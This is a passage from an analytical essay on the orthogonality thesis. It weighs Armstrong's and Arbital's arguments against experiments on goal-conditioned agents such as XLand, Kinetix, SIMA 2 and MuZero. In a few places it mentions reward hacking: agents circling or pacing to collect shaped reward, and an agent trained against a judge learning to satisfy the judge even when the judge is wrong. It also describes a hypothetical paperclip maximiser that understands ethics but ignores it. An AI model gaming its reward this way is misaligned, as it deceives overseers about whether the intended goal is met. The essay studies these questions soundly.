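3. So would a highly motivated human society with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
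4. A well-resourced human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so.
5. Neither could any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks the one about a human society trying to achieve G contradicts everything we know about human nature. But he also says that the later claims derive from the first, that no efficient agent could have goal G, so the list doesn't give seven separate reasons to reject that claim. Someone who already believes it will accept the rest. The list is persuasive mainly because some items are easier to judge than others. It is hard to say whether an efficient paperclip maximiser is possible, but easy to picture people making paperclips under threat.

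However, those people would make paperclips only to survive. To extend the argument to an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, Armstrong needs either the gunman construction or Arbital's argument that one more aim at the end of the chain makes little difference.

The claim about reinforcement learning is the closest to the experiments on goal ranges, but they can give it very little support. The claim covers every possible reward scheme, network and order of training, while a failed experiment shows only that one combination did not work. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of offline methods, the worst method's failure was weak evidence about what the best could do.

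One successful design is enough to refute the claim that the thesis fails for a particular goal. Schaul and colleagues' maze network is a small success of this kind, since it needed only a little further training on goals it had not seen. It still falls some way short of the "highly efficient real-world intelligence" on Armstrong's list.

### Attaching a goal to a question-answering system

Armstrong's other main argument for superhuman AI starts with an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a given decision would lead to. Anyone who could build an Oracle could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. This AI would ask the Oracle about the results of its options and choose the one that best served G, so the combined system would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong concludes that if no such agent is possible, then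 neither is an Oracle.

This design is again the planner with a replaceable objective, and the Oracle is its world model. It assumes that the Oracle knows whatever G requires. Armstrong thinks this assumption is safe because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and losing that ability whenever its goal changed would be very odd.

Something like this does happen in small learned models. *AnyGoal*, by Nam and colleagues, reports it in world models that had to serve a new objective. A system with that weakness is not an Oracle in Armstrong's sense, so the result doesn't contradict the argument. But it shows that a predictor can look excellent on one set of goals without being the general predictor the argument starts from.

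The human-level AI also has to think of options to ask about. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible plans, far too many to check one at a time. The AI could ask the Oracle to suggest a good plan instead, but then the Oracle has to search for plans that serve G as well as predict. The argument is convincing if the Oracle can do both for any topic, which comes close to assuming one system that can serve every goal. The existence claim requires less, since each goal could have its own Oracle.

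### Whole categories of goals out of reach

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent AIs that people might actually build. Under "convergence", these AIs would all end up with one of a small set of goals. Under "incompleteness", there would be large categories of goals that none of them could have.

He replies that convergence would have to happen even when people were actively trying to avoid it. For the vast majority of goals G, a designer who had goal G, could build a superintelligence and knew of the danger would have to fail every time to give it G. He admits that this reply is weaker against incompleteness, because he finds it easier to believe that people could never build AIs with certain kinds of goal, even though such AIs are possible in theory.

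The published paper also makes incompleteness harder to establish than an earlier draft did. In the draft, Armstrong defined it as the claim that there are "some goals" that no superintelligence of ours could have, so a single unreachable goal would be enough, whereas the published definition requires large categories of such goals.

The experiments on goal ranges don't identify such a category. A plate in a new position may be outside one robot's range, but a different network or more demonstrations would probably bring it within range. Arbital reports a better candidate from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gives significant but less than even probability to the possibility that only some goals can stay stable in powerful AI systems of limited size. One reason might be that training can properly supervise only goals that are direct functions of an agent's sensory data, which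 would exclude goals about diamonds or human welfare. This would be incompleteness in Armstrong's sense. It would threaten the trainability claim but not the existence claim, unless the obstacle applied to every possible design and not only to trained ones.

### How much support the failures remove

In the comments under Arbital's article, Christiano and another alignment researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue about how confident to be in the thesis. Yudkowsky proposes counting it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano replies that the only robust argument for the thesis is that unbounded agents, those with far more computing power than any real machine, can probably have any goal. That argument doesn't address efficiency. He would call the thesis "very likely" if the threshold were 50% efficiency,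 but not 99% certain.

Arbital's article gives limited evidence for this. It says there is "no known reason to expect" that agents with worthwhile goals have efficient counterparts while paperclip maximisers do not. It also describes work on agents that can reason about and modify themselves, all of which allow any choice of utility function. But as of early 2017, the computing time these agents needed grew doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, then size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and size 6 takes about 18 billion billion.

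Goal-conditioned agents seemed to fill this gap. They run on ordinary hardware and take the goal as a free input, so they looked like efficient versions of the unbounded formulas. But their failures show that a network can accept a goal and still pursue it badly, so taking the goal as an input does not by itself show that the goal can be chosen freely. The choice is still real within the training range, since a single set of weights served nearly all the trained goals in Jung and colleagues' experiments. The examples therefore no longer support free choice among goals in general, only among similar goals.

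The limited goal ranges of trained agents do very little to weaken the existence claim. Its support comes from the unbounded formulas, Armstrong's list and the observation that people can work skilfully towards almost anything, none of which relied on goal-conditioned agents. Evidence of a goal that no training method or design can serve would weaken the claim more, but no one in these experiments was looking for one. The claim is secure partly because it is so weak, and it may be too weak to support some of the arguments that people build on it.

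The no-extra-difficulty claim loses more, because it is about efficiency, for which there was little evidence to begin with. Working goal-conditioned agents would have been the first good examples of an efficient design with a free choice of goal. Without them, the claim again rests on Arbital's "no known reason", but the failures are not evidence that it is false. Evidence against it would be two goals that are about equally hard to achieve, where an efficient agent is possible for only one. In the corridor, an agent for cells 11 to 20 takes exactly as much training as an agent for cells 1 to 10, and the robot experiments didn't test whether equally hard goals differ in this way. They also didn't settle how much training a single agent for both halves would need.

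A goal-conditioned policy also differs from AIXI in that it may not plan at all. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a very large trained predictor with explicit planning added would be closer to AIXI, but they leave open how far current AI agents fit that description. The failures of policies that don't plan are weak evidence about such a system. The *AnyGoal* results are more of a problem for defenders, because those agents did plan, although with models that had learned only from experts.

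## The view that a narrow range of goals reflects narrow training

Perhaps the robot fumbles the mug when the plate moves because its training included too few plate positions. On this view, an agent becomes competent at a goal when its training covers that goal or similar ones, so more varied training goals should give it a wider range. Limited goal ranges would then reflect how much training researchers have done so far, and would not count against the trainability claim.

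The tests with a held-out room and with fixed recordings can't settle whether narrow training explains the narrow range of goals, because they mostly kept the training goals the same and changed the learning method or the network. Settling that question requires evidence from agents trained on far more numerous and varied goals.

### Goals spread from the states an agent has visited

Hindsight relabelling, which stores a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up, shows how narrow training could produce a narrow range of goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues also store each attempt under its original goal, so the agent does train on goals it has never reached. But its records for those goals contain only failures, from which it can learn that a route doesn't work but not which route would be better. All its examples of success involve states it has visited, so its range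 of goals tends to depend on where it has been.

Suppose the corridor agent may now walk past cell 10 and is given cell 15 as its next goal. It wanders as far as cell 11 before time runs out. Relabelling turns this attempt into an example of how to reach cell 11. Once the agent can reach cell 11 reliably, it can explore from there and will eventually reach cell 12. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum, since the relabelled goals shift from ones a random agent could reach to harder ones without anyone planning the order. A locked door between cells 12 and 13 would halt the process until the agent happened to bring the key.

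Their robot-arm experiments also suggest that learning easier goals can help an agent learn harder ones. At first they couldn't train any agent to lift a box to a target in the air, so they started half of the training runs with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could stop doing this if the target was sometimes in the air and sometimes on the table, which was easier. They also report that learning many goals can be easier than learning one, even when the researchers care about only one of them.

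### Millions of games in XLand

The AI company DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects, to test how far varied training could take an agent (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Each goal in XLand combines simple relations, such as being near, seeing or holding something. For example, the goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. About 200 basic relations yield more than 10^18 possible goals. The agent receives its goal as an input and sees the world from its own position, often with other players who have goals of their own.

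According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The researchers then tested it on 11,746 held-out tasks, and it earned some reward on 95% of them. The rest were impossible even for a human, usually because they required another player to do something the agent couldn't force. The agent could handle games it had never played, including capture the flag and hide and seek.

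"Some reward" is a low bar, since one rewarded step out of a task's 900 is enough. The agent's median score, a more demanding measure, was 112% of a reference score that the researchers calculated from the best mixture of agents they had trained. On a separate set of 42 tasks that they designed by hand, the agent averaged 585 rewarded steps out of 900.

Some of the hand-made tasks still defeated it:

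- In the gap tasks, the agent had to get near an object on the far side of a chasm, which required building a ramp across. It fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place without an exit, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent behaved as if it could never become trapped.
- In other tasks, it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. It had managed a single ramp in a similar task, even though its training worlds always provided a way up.
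- In the following task, it had to lead another player onto a particular floor. The other player was following it around, but the agent never experimented to find this out.

XLand's following task may show how training can miss a whole kind of goal. Training kept a task only if the agent was likely to do better than a player making random moves. Most goals that involve putting an opponent on a particular floor are impossible, so this filter would have discarded nearly all of them, and the agent probably had little practice at the few that were possible. After another 30 minutes of training on an easy version of the following task, the agent succeeded consistently.

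Stooke and colleagues gave the agent 100 million extra training steps on each of a selection of the hand-made tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, while an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached only 9%. On the narrow-training view, this is the result to expect if the original training left a gap in coverage, since a little practice should close such a gap.

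The agent's goal range widened because it had a supply of tasks just beyond its current ability, which hindsight relabelling also provides. A huge variety of tasks was not enough. When the researchers removed the filter and sampled tasks at random, the agent's score on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything.

### Two sizes of training pool

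XLand (2021) showed what an agent could do after very broad training, but didn't compare this with narrower training of the same kind. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, made that comparison. The team added hidden rules to XLand. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they came near each other, leaving a purple cube. With its weights frozen, the agent had to use its memory to work out such rules over several attempts at the same task.

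The team trained agents on a pool of either 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) or 25 billion (50,000 worlds combined with 500,000 games), then tested both on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Networks of the same size scored higher when trained on the larger pool. The gain was most noticeable at the 20th percentile, the score that a fifth of the tasks fall below, so the extra variety helped most where the agents were weak. It also helped the larger of two networks more. The team takes this as a sign that large networks are especially likely to overfit to a small pool.

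This is good evidence that an agent's range of goals grows with the breadth of its training. But the larger pool had more worlds, goals and rules, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the goals. The test tasks also came from the region that the pool covered, so the results are weak evidence about extrapolation.

One hand-made task, Spacer Tool, was further from the training tasks. The agent had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never arises in XLand. Human players could do it, but the agent failed. Billions of tasks from one generator may therefore include hardly any examples of a skill that people find ordinary, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to the range of skills they cover.

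### One goal in millions of situations

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) also varied the training tasks, generating tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal was always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the machine the agent had to control and the obstacles in its way changed. This tests varied situations more than varied goals, though reaching the blue shape may take walking, grasping, driving or flying.

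Their method also concentrates on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. If the agent solves a puzzle with probability p, the method rates how much it can learn from the puzzle as

p × (1 − p)

A puzzle the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves a tenth of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero. The method then trains the agent on the highest-scoring puzzles.

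Matthews and colleagues tested agents on 74 hand-designed puzzles after five billion steps of training. The agents solved most of the small puzzles and a smaller share of the medium ones. On the large ones, progress was slow and sometimes went backwards. Matthews and colleagues suggest that larger random puzzles are more likely to be impossible, which leaves the agents with less to learn from. The random generator could have produced every hand-designed puzzle, so even the failures were within what training covered in principle.

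The agent with broad experience again did better after further training. In the most striking case, a car must first drive away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this puzzle for a billion steps never reached the target, because each move in the right direction lowered its reward. The general agent solved the puzzle about 5% of the time without having seen it, and a little more training made it reliable. Training on many other tasks had achieved more than training on the task itself, but this happened with only two of the 74 puzzles. On one of the four puzzles that the researchers discuss in detail, the general agent learned more slowly than one starting from scratch.

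### Language models and goals in text

Language-model agents are the largest example supporting the narrow-training view. They receive their goals as text, and before they act, they learn to predict the next word across an enormous range of writing. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, suggests that this may prepare them for so many goals because writing is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next. To continue "To stop the dripping, she...", a model has to predict an action that suits a goal. To continue "She tightened the joint, and...", it has to predict what an action leads to. Predicting text may therefore teach a model something about choosing actions and their consequences in plumbing, chess, cookery and everything else that people write about.

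Two game-playing agents from Google DeepMind show how broader training can widen the range of instructions an agent can follow. SIMA 1 learned its language from scratch, from descriptions of the gameplay it trained on, so it could follow only instructions that used that vocabulary. Its successor starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes how the SIMA Team trained it to play through a screen, keyboard and mouse in ten virtual environments, nine of which had been used for SIMA 1. The new agent can follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin, though all its gameplay training was in English. It interprets an axe emoji next to a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. In the training environments, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1.

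SIMA 2 gained this wider range of instructions with only one new training environment, which suggests that much of the breadth came from text. But understanding more instructions doesn't necessarily mean being able to achieve more goals. When a user asked it to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and walked there. Gemini's knowledge turned an unfamiliar instruction into a familiar goal, and the agent had already learned to walk during gameplay training. The comparison also isn't a clean test of breadth, because the two agents differ in their networks and training methods as well as in the text they were trained on.

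Models trained on text, images and video also do badly at tasks in simulated or physical space, which is partly why the SIMA Team built their agent. Their training covers such tasks but does not teach them which movements carry them out. Additional training on gameplay closed much of the gap, as the narrow-training view would predict, although SIMA 2 remains further behind people at combat and gathering resources than at handling objects.

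The team tested the agent on games outside its training, using ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 50 tasks in Minecraft. They report that it generalises robustly to unseen worlds. Researchers rarely know exactly what text a language model was trained on, which makes it hard to find a task unlike its training data. ASKA helps because it only became available in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably includes less about it than about Minecraft. However, the team notes that ASKA calls for many of the same skills as the training games, such as crafting, building and fighting, so the agent was pursuing familiar kinds of goal in a new game.

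The agent can also broaden its own training. In a new environment, one Gemini model proposes tasks and another judges the agent's attempts, and the team reports that the agent learned new skills this way without human demonstrations. Unlike relabelling, this method can suggest goals that the agent has not yet reached, because the model proposing tasks can draw on the text it was trained on.

### Predictions about new goals and old ones

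If an agent's range of goals depends on the breadth of its training, the range should keep growing as training becomes more varied. The agent should also stay competent at old goals while it learns new ones, because on this view competence accumulates with coverage. It would count against the view if more varied training stopped helping with new goals, or if the agent steadily got worse at old ones.

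The two task pools of the Adaptive Agents Team support the first prediction, but two points can't show whether a curve is about to flatten. The slow progress on large Kinetix puzzles looks more like a plateau, though the share of solvable puzzles may have fallen at the same time. A plateau could also occur because the network is too small. In the corridor, a memorising policy with room for only 100 entries could learn cells 11 to 20 only by overwriting its entries for cells 1 to 10. A plateau would be much more damaging if it persisted with larger networks and a steady supply of solvable tasks. It would also matter whether agents trained separately on the missed goals could reach them, since a goal that no agent can reach may just be hard.

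The evidence on old goals is mixed. Stooke and colleagues took 13 versions of their agent, saved at different points in the last stage of training, and had them play hide and seek against one another. Later versions were generally better at both hiding and seeking, with no sign of forgetting. But hide and seek wasn't one of the training games, so the result concerns skills that carried over to a new game.

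Their main measure of progress can also miss large losses on individual tasks. They ranked each agent's scores from lowest to highest and judged one agent better than another if its scores were at least as high at every rank and higher at one or more. Suppose an agent scores 20% on task A, 50% on task B and 90% on task C, and after further training scores 90% on A, 60% on B and 20% on C. Its ranked scores go from 20, 50 and 90 to 20, 60 and 90, which counts as an improvement even though the agent has become much worse at C.

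*SIMA 2* offers more direct evidence that agents need continued training to keep old abilities. The team mixed gameplay with ordinary Gemini training data and found the mixture crucial for preserving the model's original abilities, such as dialogue and reasoning, which learning to play games would evidently have eroded otherwise. The prediction about old goals therefore needs the qualification that an agent keeps its competence if its training continues to cover the old goals as well as the new ones. This is still consistent with the idea that an agent's range of goals reflects the breadth of its training, but that breadth has to be maintained, and an agent that learns one thing after another may not gain a wider range at all.

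### Whether the view can explain any failure

Because no training covers everything, critics can object that the view is safe from refutation. Whenever an agent fails, the view's defenders can find something missing from training and say that more of it would have helped. The explanation of the gap tasks has this weakness, because it was after seeing the agent fall into an inescapable place that Stooke and colleagues pointed out that the training worlds had none. The extra training on the following task is also weak evidence, because practising a task until an agent can do it shows that the task is learnable, which is consistent with nearly every view.

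The objection is right about explanations after the fact, but researchers can also use the view to make predictions. They could add pits to the XLand training worlds, without adding any task that involves crossing one, and predict that the new agent would avoid chasms. If it avoided only the kinds of pit it saw in training, the view's defenders would have to move towards the claim that agents learn exactly what they practise. To check whether the pits themselves made the difference, researchers could add a matching number of ordinary worlds to another agent's training.

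Testing predictions like this requires a way to measure, before a test is run, how far it is from training. Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one goal gives a reward and the other doesn't. Take the goals "be near the purple sphere" and "be near the purple sphere while holding the yellow cube". The agent may or may not be near the sphere, and may or may not be holding the cube, which gives four situations. The goals disagree only when the agent is near the sphere without the cube, so the distance is 1/4. With such a measure, researchers could widen the training goals in stages and check whether success at a given distance rises as the view predicts.

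By this measure, however, the gap tasks are not unusual. Getting near an object is one of the most common goals in XLand, and the agent failed because of the chasm, much as the corridor agent that compares two numbers would fail if it met a locked door. Failing at a familiar goal in an unfamiliar world weakens the claim that the agent was generally capable, but it isn't evidence that competence depends on the choice of goal. To draw conclusions about goal range, researchers have to measure the novelty of the goal separately from the novelty of the situation, and most of the large experiments change both.

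Every agent's range of goals has limits, but this alone doesn't weaken the trainability claim, because a different agent could pursue each goal. The claim would be in doubt if training could easily extend the range in some directions but not at all in others.

The way researchers produce training goals gives some reason to expect this. Nearly all the reward-based training here depends on an automatic check of whether the agent has succeeded. XLand computes which relations hold between objects, Kinetix detects when two shapes touch, and relabelling needs a function that takes any state and finds a goal it satisfies. The SIMA Team also used tasks that a program can verify for its reinforcement learning. Position and contact are easy to check, so researchers can generate millions of goals about them, but no such check exists for whether a person's life has gone well.

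Agents can be trained on goals that a simple program can't check. Demonstrations need no automatic check, but they require people who can already do the task. The judging model in SIMA 2's self-training can score goals that a simple program can't, but an agent trained against a judge learns to satisfy it even when it is wrong. Christiano suggests that training can properly supervise only some kinds of goal. If he is right, more tasks from the same generators would not remove that limit. So far, the experiments have widened training mostly among goals that are easy to check, so they can't show whether agents would learn to pursue other kinds of goal as readily.

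## The view that learned competence is tied to the goals it was trained on

On a third view, we should expect a trained robot to fumble a mug when the plate moves, because an agent's intelligence develops through training on particular goals. Those goals determine which situations the agent encounters, which mistakes are penalized and which differences between situations matter, and everything the agent knows comes from that process. Its competence is therefore limited to its training goals and similar ones. More varied training would add more skills of the same kind, but it would never produce a general ability that could serve any goal.

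People who hold this view rely on four claims, and often run them together:

- Goals select knowledge. An agent keeps only the information about its world that helps with the goals it trains on.
- Some goals train better than others. Rewarding one goal can produce a skilled agent where rewarding another produces nothing.
- Agents learn values and skills in a single process, so an agent can't have certain skills without certain values.
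- Traits shift together. Training that changes one habit also changes others that nobody meant to touch.

The trainability claim would be in doubt if certain skills required certain values, or if some goals trained badly under every possible method. Selective knowledge doesn't undermine it, because each goal could have its own agent with its own knowledge. Linked traits would undermine it only if no further training could separate them.

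### Knowledge that serves one goal

An agent with limited memory can't record everything about its world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it should leave out whatever makes no difference to its planning. The planners they have in mind work out how good each state is by repeatedly applying a rule called the Bellman update:

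new v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

Here v(s) is the current estimate of how good state s is, a is the action the policy picks, r is the reward for it, s′ is the state the model predicts will follow, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if this update gives the same results with either model. Their predictions may differ, as long as the difference never changes a value.

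Suppose the corridor agent's only goal is to be in cell 8, and it scores each cell at minus its distance from there. Its model wrongly predicts that a step right from cell 8 leads to cell 7 instead of cell 9. Both cells are one step from the goal and score −1, so the mistake never affects a plan. The same mistake becomes serious if the goal changes to cell 15. Cell 9 is six steps from the new goal and cell 7 is eight, so the planner treats a step right from cell 8 as moving away from the goal.

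Adding goals removes mistakes of this kind. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models can only shrink as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left (assuming it was among the candidates). They also calculate how fast. In an environment with S states and A actions, take m policies and k value functions, none of which is a mere combination of the others. The number of independent ways in which an acceptable model can still differ from the true one is then at most

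S × (S × A − m × k)

The corridor has 20 cells and three actions, and three policies are enough to cover the actions. Goals in cells 1 to 10 give ten value functions, which leave up to 20 × (60 − 30) = 600 degrees of freedom in which a model can be wrong, while goals in all 20 cells leave none. For example, a step right from cell 14 really ends in cell 15, but one model that fits the first ten goals predicts that it ends in cell 14 half the time and cell 16 the other half. For a goal in cell 8, those cells are six and eight steps away, which averages to seven, the same distance as from cell 15. The averages match for all ten training goals. But when the goal is cell 15, the model wrongly predicts that a step right from cell 14 never reaches it.

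Leaving details out of a model can also improve the policies learned from it. Grimm and colleagues gathered data by taking random actions, learned a model from the data, used the model to work out a policy and tested that policy in the real environment. They compared value-equivalent models with conventional ones trained to predict every transition. In a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models were small. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes the more general point that a specialised agent needn't learn features of its environment that are irrelevant to its reward.

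There is a good reason for a capable agent to have knowledge that fits its own goals and not others. This is the best argument for the third view, and it is exact. It also implies that training on more goals weakens the tie between competence and goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extends that result to agents with no explicit model.

### What MuZero's model could and couldn't do

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, plans with a learned model. The model predicts rewards, values and MuZero's own likely moves, rather than the next screen or board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero as an application of Grimm and colleagues' principle, so it is a good system in which to look for knowledge that serves only one goal.

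He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the learned models with the real environments. The models' predictions of how well their own agents' policies would do were nearly perfect one or two steps ahead and got steadily worse up to the longest horizon tested, which was ten steps in the control tasks and five in Breakout.

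The models were less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely the sequence, the larger the model's error in predicting its reward. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large, so an early model often didn't rate a better policy as better.

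MuZero normally guides its search with a "policy prior", a learned guess at which actions are worth considering. To test the learned model alone, He and colleagues replaced the prior with one that treats all actions equally, and replaced MuZero's learned estimates of distant positions with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the true rules of the environment. Besides saving time, the prior had kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was accurate.

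This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a trained planner a new objective. A new objective will often call for actions that the old policy never took, and MuZero's model is least reliable about those actions. In their experiments, He and colleagues tested only new ways of pursuing the old objective, so extending their results to new objectives is an inference, though a fairly safe one for objectives that call for unfamiliar behaviour.

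It is less clear that MuZero's goal is to blame for its model's poor performance on unfamiliar policies. He and colleagues hypothesised that this weakness would arise because the model's data came from the agent's earlier policies, and someone who thinks limited goal ranges come from narrow training would give the same explanation. The world models in Nam and colleagues' experiments were trained to predict states, with no reward signal, and they also did worse on unfamiliar combinations of position and action. MuZero's model also made errors about its own agent's behaviour, which a truly value-equivalent model would not. He and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models that learn from a richer signal, such as reconstructing what the agent sees.

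Other results point both ways:

- *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) trained MuZero on sets of robot-arm tasks and tested it on different ones. Without any practice on the new tasks, it did better than an agent that learned action values without a model. The paper also suggests that MuZero's model may over-represent features that matter to its training tasks.
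- *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) examined three systems that predict the future in a compressed internal code. High reward didn't imply that the model had captured how the environment works, particularly when the system learned from images.
- Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, agree that neural world models are usually tied to their training task. Their own model predicts reward from only a small, structured part of its internal state, and it can adapt to new rewards defined over that part without any further experience of the environment.

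The last of these suggests that the tie between competence and goals depends on design as well as training. But even a very close tie does not weaken the existence claim, because that claim allows a different agent for each goal. It does not weaken the trainability claim either, since a researcher can repeat the training with a different goal.

How much knowledge an agent needs depends on its goal. Reaching cell 8 requires almost none, so one might reply that an agent with only a shortcut for that goal isn't intelligent enough for the orthogonality thesis to apply to it. A paperclip maximiser needs a great deal of knowledge because its goal involves so many intermediate steps. Selective knowledge does weaken the convenient version of the constructive argument, in which someone builds one intelligence and then gives it any objective they like.

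### Goals that train better than others

Jessica Taylor argues that reinforcement learning is a "non-orthogonal architecture", meaning that some reward functions produce more capable agents than others. Her example is Minecraft, a game that players can finish only after a long chain of steps. Rewarding an agent for finishing the game fails in practice, because an untrained agent never gets near the end. An agent rewarded for exploring and collecting new resources is much more likely to win, even though it wasn't rewarded for winning.

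Taylor applies the same idea to evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that leave many descendants, but organisms don't generally try to maximise their descendants. They want food, safety and company, perhaps because an animal can learn to satisfy such wants within its lifetime, whereas feedback about descendants comes too late to help. On this account, certain values are especially good at making agents capable, and any search process will tend to find them. Taylor accepts that some architecture may exist in which intelligence and goals are fully independent, but she thinks this has little bearing on the architectures we have.

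The philosopher Leonard Dung also starts from reinforcement learning but is more optimistic that competence is independent of goals. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that reinforcement learning already shows something like the orthogonality thesis on a small scale, since researchers can train a system to excel at maximising more or less any reward function, however silly. A footnote adds that there are constraints, such as that the reward must not be too sparse. Taylor's Minecraft case is a clear example of these constraints.

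An agent in a corridor starts in cell 3, earns one point for reaching cell 15, and has only 12 steps per run. If it picks at random between moving left, moving right and staying put, it will succeed about once in 531,000 runs. If it also gains one point for each step towards cell 15 and loses one for each step away, it gets useful feedback from its first move.

The bonus also leaves the agent's best plan unchanged. Any route from cell 3 to cell 15 collects exactly 12 bonus points, because the points gained and lost on any detour cancel out. The shaped reward here changes how quickly the agent learns to reach cell 15, but gives it no reason to prefer anything else.

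Shaped rewards aren't always harmless. If the agent earned a point for each step right and lost nothing for stepping left, it could earn more reward by pacing between cells 3 and 4 until the run ended, provided runs were long enough. Dung mentions real video-game systems that move in circles indefinitely to collect reward instead of playing the game. A Minecraft agent that earns points for every new resource may likewise keep gathering when it could be finishing the game. Taylor acknowledges that her agent is "mis-aligned" with the goal of winning. Her example shows that a reward for winning alone trains badly, but not that a capable agent whose goal is winning is unattainable.

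Researchers can design the bonus so that it cancels out, as in the corridor, or use it early on and then withdraw it. Other methods can also help where direct practice fails, as hindsight relabelling did with the bit puzzle and broad earlier training did with Kinetix's car jump.

Companies now make language-model agents roughly by building a capable model first and then adjusting its goals. Evolution couldn't do this, so the fact that it never produced animals that consciously maximise their descendants is weak evidence about what developers could produce if they tried.

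Still, a version of Taylor's claim would be a serious problem for the trainability claim. Suppose that, for some goal, training could produce high competence only by rewarding something else, and that the agent always kept that other thing as its final goal. Removing that reward would either make the agent lose its skill or leave its aims unchanged. Training could then produce capable agents, but never one with the first goal. Dung allows for this possibility, calling it an open question whether a wide variety of reward functions could train the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only a few could, he says, then complex abilities would limit which goals a system can have.

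None of the experiments here settle the question, because almost all of them measure the agent's success and not its goals. Settling it would take something like training several agents to win using different shaped rewards, removing those rewards, and then putting the agents in situations where winning conflicts with gathering resources. If all of them kept gathering resources no matter what anyone did to change this, Taylor's argument would become an argument about final goals.

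### Values and skills from the same lessons

Some philosophers think that a mind can't learn to reason well in general without also learning to respond to moral considerations. Dung discusses the best-known statement of this view, by Peter Railton, who suggests that learning what is morally relevant in a situation and learning what is factually relevant depend on each other. One piece of evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If the two kinds of learning do have a common basis, then responsiveness to ethical features may be a deep property of any highly intelligent system, "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Railton's claim is about what would tend to happen by default, not about every possible superintelligence.

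Dung answers that an agent can understand morality without caring about it. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser might give the best answers to ethical questions and write excellent papers on them, yet have no motive to act accordingly. Being able to reconsider its goal would not give it a reason to do so, since changing the goal would usually mean fewer paperclips. Dung says that anyone who wants to refute the thesis along these lines has to show that certain final goals are a precondition for having or learning certain abilities.

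I think this answer works better against a claim about minds that have finished learning than against a claim about how minds learn. Being "responsive" to ethical features could mean noticing them or being moved by them. If it means noticing them, Dung is right. But Railton could say that a child learns to notice that someone is hurt partly because it matters to the child, and that a learner who never cared would never have become so perceptive. Caring would then be the sort of precondition Dung asks for.

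The evidence from psychopaths is hard to use here. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real-life examples of people who understand moral theory well but aren't motivated by it, while Railton relies on their deficits. Both could be right about different people, and a correlation between two deficits doesn't show that one causes the other. Even if humans learn through caring, a machine might learn the same things from text or prediction errors.

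*The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor's longer essay, offers a reason why some values might suit some minds better. A value takes less code to specify if it reuses concepts the mind already has. Suppose a mind's reasoning machinery takes a million bits to specify, and two goals take 100 bits each on their own. If one goal can reuse 20 bits' worth of concepts from the machinery, the agent with that goal has a program 20 bits shorter. Under the weighting that AIXI uses, which halves for every extra bit, that agent is about a million times more probable.

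This contradicts the strong form of the thesis as Taylor reads it, on which the two lengths should simply add up. It is much weaker evidence against the trainability claim, because 20 bits in a million would make almost no difference to someone building either agent, and training isn't a random draw from all programs. Taylor also gives examples in which a value requires a skill. For instance, an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal. This is compatible with the trainability claim, which is about highly capable agents. The claim would be in doubt if a skill required a value.

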